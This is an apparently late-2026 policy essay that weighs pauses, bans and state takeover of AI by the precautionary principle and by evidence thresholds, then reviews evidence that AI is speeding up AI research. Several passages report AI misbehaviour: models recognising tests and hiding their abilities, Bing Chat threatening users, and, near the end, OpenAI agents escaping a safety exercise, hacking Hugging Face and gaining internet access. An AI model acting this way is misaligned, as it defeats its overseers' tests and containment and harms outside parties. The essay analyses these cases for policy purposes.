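The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Those gains would matter a great deal to somebody with an incurable disease, though a healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might care little about them. The condition is easier to meet if the law forbids only superintelligence.

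Human extinction is clearly unacceptable. But using maximin also requires that the minimum it guarantees be acceptable. Nick Bostrom would say that it isn't, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades. Most people, though, do seem to regard an ordinary lifespan as acceptable. A more practical difficulty is that a ban guarantees the minimum only if it works.

Extinction from AI is at least a realistic threat in Gardiner's sense, because many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of it. Expert concern can still be mistaken. One of Gardiner's main examples was genetically modified crops, and Sunstein says it now looks badly out of date.

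AI therefore meets some of Gardiner's conditions much better than others. The conditions support a well-enforced ban on superintelligence alone more strongly than a halt to advanced AI in general, which would give up more of the gains.

A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. Regret is the difference between what you get and the best you could have got by choosing differently, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the one-step gamble, ordinary life is worth 1 and a successful superintelligence would add b. The regret is b if we ban a superintelligence that would have been safe, and 1 if we build one that turns out to be deadly. Minimax regret therefore favours a ban when b is below 1 and building when b is above 1, whereas maximin favours a ban however large b is. With Bostrom's figures, 1,400 years of life instead of 40, b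 is 34 and the two rules conflict.

### Keeping the choice open

Precaution can also be justified without pessimism. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a reversible choice has extra value if better information may arrive later. The standard example in later work is logging a rainforest. An owner who waits can still cut it down next year, but cutting it down now is irreversible.

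Suppose there is a 30% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that it would otherwise make life 50% better. If life today is valued at 1 and extinction at 0, building it now is worth 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, slightly more than the 1 from never building it. Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether it is deadly. A government that waits can build it in the 70% of cases where it is safe, and stop in the other 30%. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.35, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

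The option to decide later is therefore worth 0.30, and waiting is better if the loss from delay is smaller than that. In this example, the government only learns from the research which case it is in; the research does not make superintelligence any safer. The option would be worth 0.15 if the research detected only half of the deadly cases, and nothing if it detected none.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) uses this idea to argue that when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. The argument is limited because delay can also be irreversible. Greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait for better climate science, and if AI development is delayed, people die of diseases that an earlier superintelligence might have cured.

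A pause may reveal some facts about AI by giving people longer to study existing models, but others may emerge only from building larger ones. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know how people learn about a technology and does not trust the company in charge of it. They find that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the company can scale up at any time, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Of the policies that achieve this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator could carry out without binding itself in advance. This favours a controlled slowdown over a complete halt or full speed, provided the regulator can measure the company's speed and enforce the limit.

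### Can a government undo a pause, a ban or a monopoly?

*A pause* is the easiest of the three to reverse, because it ends on a date or when a condition is met. Its effects may outlast the pause, for example if a rival takes the lead during it. A pause with no fixed end date, such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, may also last longer than the word "pause" implies.

A legislature can repeal a permanent ban, but the longer the ban lasts, the harder it becomes to resume the work. Researchers move to other fields, companies close, and governments might even have dismantled the chip factories under a treaty. The forum post *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* warns that even a pause makes long-term stagnation more likely. Stagnation would be a serious loss, but people could still change their minds in 50 years, which they could not do after extinction.

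The experience of French industry and American reactors suggests that a state monopoly can be reversed, but voters in both countries kept the power to replace their governments. Voters might lose that power if a state project built superintelligence. Nationalisation is therefore easy enough to reverse while the project is failing or progressing slowly, but may become impossible to reverse if the project succeeds.

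Option value therefore favours a pause over a takeover if the two would reduce the danger by similar amounts. It also favours a takeover with a fixed expiry date, agreed before the project begins, over one without.

### When the remedy could be catastrophic too

Manson's main objection concerns what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The standard reply is that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence, for example, might deprive humanity of its only defence against a future plague.

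Unlike that example, the danger of tyranny from a state monopoly is not far-fetched. Suppose a government nationalises the AI companies to reduce the risk of extinction. The state project would still be trying to build superintelligence, so its worst outcome would still be extinction, and it would add a new way to end up with a permanent dictatorship. Private development has the same two worst outcomes, because an executive could also seize power, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Even a ban could end in extinction if a secret project survived it.

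The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed another formal version of precaution, which rules out any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied to AI policy, it would rule out every option, as expected from Sunstein's objection.

The government then has to compare likelihoods, however roughly. Suppose it thinks private development carries a 5% to 20% risk of extinction, and that nationalisation would cut this risk by a quarter but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 1 to 10 percentage points. The risk of extinction would then fall by 1.25 to 5 points. If the two disasters are equally bad, the government cannot tell from these estimates whether nationalisation would reduce the overall danger, so it cannot claim that nationalisation is the cautious choice.

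A government could try to narrow the ranges of its estimates, add safeguards against a coup, or choose a different remedy. Strict licensing of several private developers would leave more of the race in place than nationalisation would, but it would give no single project control over the technology.

### Proportionality and consistency

For cases like this, Steel proposes proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a precautionary rule must not forbid the remedy it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome remedy that passes this test. To find a workable rule, Steel would set a safety target, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

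A precautionary rule for AI might aim to avoid both extinction and permanent dictatorship. If the mere possibility of either outcome triggers the rule, it forbids private development, a state monopoly and a ban, so it is inconsistent. A stricter rule might require a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence. It would still forbid private development of superintelligence, because researchers have described how people could lose control and have seen early signs of misbehaviour in existing models. It would also forbid a state monopoly, because Forethought has described several mechanisms for an AI-enabled coup, and many leaders have used state power to stay in office.

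Supporters of a government takeover therefore can't rely on laboratory evidence and theory to establish the danger of extinction while dismissing tyranny as speculation. Opponents of state power must also apply the same standard of evidence to both dangers. A short, verified pause is more likely to be justified as a precaution, since the case that it would cause a catastrophe is weaker. A global halt lasting decades is harder to judge, because even Barnett and Scher, who want one, see a medium risk that it would lock in a bad political order.

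Efficiency then means choosing the cheapest measure that meets the safety target. A permanent ban would be disproportionate if tests and licensing would meet the target, but its high cost alone would not rule it out if nothing less would. The economist Alan Randall adds that a government should accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. By that standard, a pause with a large research programme needs less evidence to justify it than the same pause without one.

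### One release or all of them?

Governments also have to decide whether to apply the precautionary principle to each new model separately or to all of them together. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a single new model may add very little risk and bring large benefits. Every release could therefore pass when judged separately, even if their combined risk called for a ban. In her view, the principle doesn't settle which approach is right, and she expects politicians to take the short-term view and judge each release separately.

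Häggström makes the same point with a figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model were allowed its own 2%, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases. The obvious solution is to set one limit for the whole programme and count each release's risk against it. Governments would then have to negotiate how to divide that limit between companies and countries, which would be difficult.

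The AI Futures Project has suggested a monthly limit on existential risk, such as 1% for each company. Even under that limit, if five companies each took an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach 45% within a year.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could keep to a monthly ceiling close to this one without delaying AI so long that a rival caught up. In Gan's scenario, which covers one company, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can add up to 12 months before a rival catches up. Without new safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Halving the risk takes about three months if all the company's compute goes to safety research, so getting below the ceiling takes at least 17 months.

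One feasible plan is for a company to put all its compute into safety research first and then develop AI at the usual pace. Because compute keeps growing, the company can later carry out its planned research with a smaller share of its chips. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements.

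If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator who promised both would be relying on a number as uncertain as the risk.

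## How much evidence should a government need before it acts?

A government should act when it has good reason to think that a measure will prevent more harm than it causes. That judgement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much of that risk the measure would remove, what it would cost, and what new dangers it would create.

### A formula for the threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C, removes a share r of the risk, and adds a probability q of some other harm M, such as a dictatorship. The measure is worth taking when

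p × r × L > C + q × M

If L and M are both 100, meaning the loss of everything people value, C is 2, and q is 1%, then the right-hand side is 3. If the measure removes half the risk, p must be above 6%. If it removes a tenth, p must be above 30%. If it removes less than 3%, p would have to be above 100%, so no evidence of danger could justify the measure.

Evidence that a measure works matters as much as evidence of danger. A trial showing that inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use of a model could strengthen the case for a treaty as much as another frightening laboratory result.

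The table applies the formula to several measures, again with L and M at 100. The inputs are illustrative and match earlier examples where possible. For instance, the cost of the pause is roughly the share of people who die in a year.

| Measure | C | r | q | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure and testing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1% |
| One-year verified pause | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.25% | 10% |
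| Permanent ban, well enforced | 9 | 0.7 | 2% | 16% |
| State takeover | 1 | 0.2 | 3% | 20% |
| Permanent ban, poorly enforced | 9 | 0.2 | 2% | 55% |

On these figures, a well-enforced ban costs nine times as much as a takeover but needs slightly less evidence of danger, because it removes far more of the risk. If the takeover's chance of ending in tyranny were 10% instead of 3%, its threshold would rise to 55%. A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still.

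Multiplying the average p by the average r can overstate how much risk a measure would remove. Suppose a government sees two equally likely possibilities. Either AI is dangerous and hard to restrain, with p at 40% and r at 0.1, or it is harmless and r would be 0.5. The measure would remove 4 percentage points of risk if AI is dangerous and none if it is harmless, which averages 2 points and falls short of the 3 needed. Multiplying the average p of 20% by the average r of 0.3 gives 6 points, which wrongly suggests that the measure is justified. It is plausible that AI would be harder to restrain if it were dangerous, because governments would be most tempted to cheat on a ban if the technology were very powerful.

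### Acting too early and waiting too long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the evidence dilemma to AI's abilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The report is itself an example. It covers research published before December 2025, so a minister who read it a year later would learn nothing about Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Some test results are also becoming less informative because, according to the survey, models now recognise more often that they are being tested. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass its tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8.6%.

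A government can use the same arithmetic to work out how much evidence it needs. If it starts with p at 2%, it would reach 6% after seeing something about three times as likely to happen if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To reach 30%, it would need evidence 21 times as likely. The evidence of danger can therefore be nearly seven times weaker if the measure is known to remove half of the risk instead of a tenth.

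A government that acts at a 6% threshold will also act unnecessarily 94% of the time. In the example, the loss from an unnecessary measure is 3, while the loss from failing to take a necessary one is 47 (the 50 it would have saved, minus the 3). A government should therefore accept at most about sixteen false alarms for each real catastrophe. Few politicians would want to defend that record, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence than the formula requires.

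### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, and asked for rules based on science and fact. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Two years later his office was promoting recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

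*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting is one reason governments have so little. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And a good record is little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time.

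A law that applies only when there is evidence of danger can also discourage companies from looking for that evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. An AI company that expected to have to shut down its product after a bad test result would have a similar reason not to run the test.

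Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation. But they think it makes process regulation more urgent, because process regulation costs less and produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

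Casper and colleagues were replying partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, which argued that any "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks behind it. They complain that five of the 17 had undisclosed links to for-profit companies, including Meta. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which stressed scientific doubt to delay regulation. These criticisms are a reason to check who is asking for proof, but they don't show that the request is wrong.

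The two sides agree more than this suggests. In July 2025 all 17, joined by three others, acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Most of these measures would fit on Casper and colleagues' list.

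They still differ in emphasis over how to judge a danger. Bommasani's group wants regulators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to existing tools such as search engines. This approach works well for a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens, because researchers can give one group of novices the chatbot and another a search engine, then compare their results. It is much less useful for superintelligence, which has no existing equivalent.

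Neither side's argument justifies a takeover or a ban. No regulation is more substantive or commits a government further than these two measures, so a government could accept Casper and colleagues' distinction and still demand more evidence for them.

### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

The formula is little use if nobody can estimate p. Arvind Narayanan, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A probability can come from past frequencies, a well-tested theory or somebody's judgement. An insurer can count car accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and no such theory predicts them. That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on it makes speculation look more precise than it is, which they call "pseudo-quantification".

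A forecaster's record on other questions is not much help either. Suppose she gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. She was probably exaggerating, because if her forecasts were right, there was only a 5% chance that none of the events would happen. But it took 300 forecasts to find that out, whereas extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the forecast.

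Data about existing AI do not solve the problem. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, writes that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind expert estimates, and suggests that analysts express uncertainty with something other than a single probability. The chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) calls for questioning experts in a more structured way and treating the numbers more critically.

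The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid judging the probability by refusing to state it. They observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. But governments have no observed frequencies or tested theory for estimating that risk either, so they must be judging an invasion very unlikely. A government that leaves AI companies alone is likewise acting as if p were below the threshold for every available measure.

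Uncertainty about whether the risk is high enough to justify restrictions also weakens both the case for them and the case against them. The same doubt applies to r and q, since there are no statistics on how often a state-run AI project leads to a dictatorship.

A rough range for p can also be enough to judge some measures. If p is anywhere between 2% and 50%, the disclosure and testing rules in the table are worthwhile and the poorly enforced ban is not. Whether the pause, the takeover and the well-enforced ban are worthwhile depends on where in that range p lies. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore most damaging to these three measures, which people disagree about most, and hardly affects the low-cost disclosure and testing rules.

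### Who has to prove what?

When evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, so who carries that burden can matter more than how the test is worded.

| Proposal or measure | What someone must show | Who must show it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support | People who want to build it | The ban continues |
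| Khanna's bill | Enough to win a licensing agency's approval | The developer | The work stays illegal |
| Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence | Nothing, because Congress would already have decided | Nobody | The ban continues |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | A security concern that officials never published | Officials, to themselves | Officials decide |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department, to a federal court | The model stays available |

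A demand for "broad scientific consensus" gives a determined minority a great deal of power. Tobacco companies exploited this to delay regulation by insisting that scientists still disagreed about smoking. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the same tactic could prolong a ban, because a small group of researchers who thought no superintelligence could ever be safe might withhold consensus for decades.

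An agency can decide without unanimity, but it may lean towards refusal. The public would blame officials who approved a disastrous model, while patients would never learn that a blocked model could have found a cure. The agency might also lean towards approval, because it would get most of its information from the companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence that people submit to American regulators, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of a decision by supplying large amounts of highly technical material. The study also distinguishes advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice to the policy they prefer, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens it. Campaigners for a ban can be advocates in this sense as easily as companies can.

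### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and the company confirmed it was genuine. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls would cause harm reaching the thresholds Ackerman cited (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage).

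Under a draft bill tied to Anthropic, independent evaluators would examine each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court to act. The court could halt a model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

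Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluators' findings, and the judge would decide "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the formula, the judge would have to count C but might leave out part of L.

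The word "imminent" is another obstacle. In the policy framework behind the bill, Anthropic (2026) defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which could include a danger several years away. Loss of control might develop over several generations of models, none of which poses an imminent threat at release.

The draft also appears to leave judges to decide how probable the harm must be. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Under that standard, a judge deciding whether a model will cause a catastrophe would have to allow one with a 40% chance of doing so. A judge deciding whether the model carries a serious risk could block it at a far lower probability, as long as the evidence for that risk was good. A statute could avoid this confusion by stating how probable the harm must be, as well as how large.

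Under the formula, delaying one model by 45 days should require little evidence, because the delay would do far less harm than a catastrophe. The best argument for a stricter test is that officials might abuse the power. They forced Fable off the market in June without publishing their evidence, and a court hearing would make it harder to do that again. But a hearing would provide much of this protection even if the law dropped the word "imminent" and required the judge to weigh the harm from acting against the harm from not acting.

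Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so the federal test could become the only one. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

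In June, Anthropic wanted any override of state laws to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Mowshowitz was unimpressed, because legislators tend to treat a company's first offer as a starting point for compromise.

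### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can also decide what evidence would be enough before they have it. They can do this with an advance trigger, a rule that a stated measure will follow if a stated event happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey, describes some frameworks that require new precautions when evidence of danger appears and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, mostly voluntarily.

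People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a trigger. Suppose a sceptic puts p at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 50%, and both agree that a certain event would be 20 times as likely if catastrophe were coming. After that event, the sceptic's estimate should rise to 17% and the pessimist's to 95%. Both estimates would then exceed the 16% threshold for the well-enforced ban in the table. The sceptic gives up little by accepting the trigger beforehand, because he thinks the event will probably never happen.

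A trigger for government action has to allow for the time a government needs to respond. Suppose officials want inspections in place before AI can complete a month of skilled research (about 20 working days) unaided. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months and inspections take a year to set up, that length will grow eightfold in the meantime. Officials would therefore have to start setting up inspections when AI can complete a task of two and a half days, which would seem harmless to most people.

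Someone also has to notice that the event has happened. A company might avoid running the decisive test, and a model that recognised the test might hide its abilities. One solution is to treat an inconclusive result as a trigger. Several developers did this in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting without proof of danger was reasonable because the safeguards imposed little burden and the developers could remove them later.

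The same rule would be too strict for a takeover or a permanent ban, because a government can almost never rule out a catastrophe. Before taking either step, it would need positive evidence, such as repeated findings by independent teams that models were evading control, as well as evidence that the measure would work. A single dramatic event can be a poor guide. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support a federal bill. Those abilities were a good reason to regulate cyber risks, but they showed much less about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

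Even a well-written trigger may fail. A government that had promised to pause might decide not to because a rival was too close, much as Anthropic's safety policy once allowed an exception if competitors were less careful. Legislators can make a trigger harder to ignore by having an independent body declare that it has been met and making the measure take effect unless they vote to stop it.

### Why reversible steps need less evidence

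A government loses less from a false alarm if it can undo the measure. In the first example, the measure halved the risk, cost 2 and added a 1% chance of disaster, so p had to exceed 6%. Now suppose the government will learn a quarter of the way through whether the danger is real and can stop if it isn't. The measure still costs 2 if the danger is real, but only 0.5 if it isn't. If the shorter commitment also cuts the added chance of disaster to 0.25%, the threshold for p falls to about 1.5%.

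That calculation assumes that the measure produces the information and that the government actually stops. An expiry date makes the second assumption safer, because supporters then have to produce fresh evidence to renew the measure, instead of opponents having to prove that it has become unnecessary.

Some of a developer's decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it cannot recall weights it has published. A regulator therefore needs less evidence to delay the publication of weights than to delay a hosted service with the same abilities.

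## What does the evidence show at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026 there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and that AI agents sometimes get round the limits their developers set. The evidence about the probability of a catastrophe is much weaker. There is hardly any evidence about whether a pause, a ban or nationalisation would prevent one.

### How long a task can AI complete?

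METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year, and the longest would reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

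The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Such an error would matter less for forecasting than its size suggests, because horizons now grow 2.3-fold in a little over four months.

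The older part of the trend probably exaggerates progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the exaggeration should have little effect on the growth measured since then.

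A bigger limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder to do for choosing a research direction. METR also tried some tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

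AI also does less well in ordinary work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons were growing at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would mean that AI's performance at work was about a year and a half behind its performance in tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer.

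### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR measured progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

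That figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

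Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This matters because faster research is dangerous mainly if safety work falls behind. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear that alignment will not keep up.

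In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute still grows at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so tripling that rate of improvement with experiments unchanged takes nine times the labour.

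Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up. Such reports are weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

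The acceleration in AI progress may not sustain itself for long. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Extra labour has doubled the pace of progress, which is evidence against the most pessimistic economists' views, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

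Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

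On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks the observed acceleration was already enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold, held the evidence and decided when to announce the result. A government trigger would share this weakness if it relied on companies' reports.

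OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how much research they delegate to AI. The table uses figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| What the company measured | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' success on tasks that take people two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
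| OpenAI: agents' success on tasks that take people four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Anthropic: share of research work that Claude led | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |

OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated during this period, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Anthropic's measure relies partly on ratings by Claude, and "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Performance is also uneven, with OpenAI's agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model that they discussed, they credited all to people,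 but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped find key insights for Astra's successor.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous commenter, argues that these data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did in July, but the number of experiments each one runs has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, a close competitor should show something similar. OpenAI may lack the chips to run more experiments, but that is the same bottleneck that might stop the acceleration.

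### What have AI agents done without permission?

In the best-known incident of 2026, which Senator Sanders cited in support of his bill, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. The incident also caused considerable disruption at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

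In September there was another failure, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The precautions adopted after July had not prevented it, although they may have made it less serious. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

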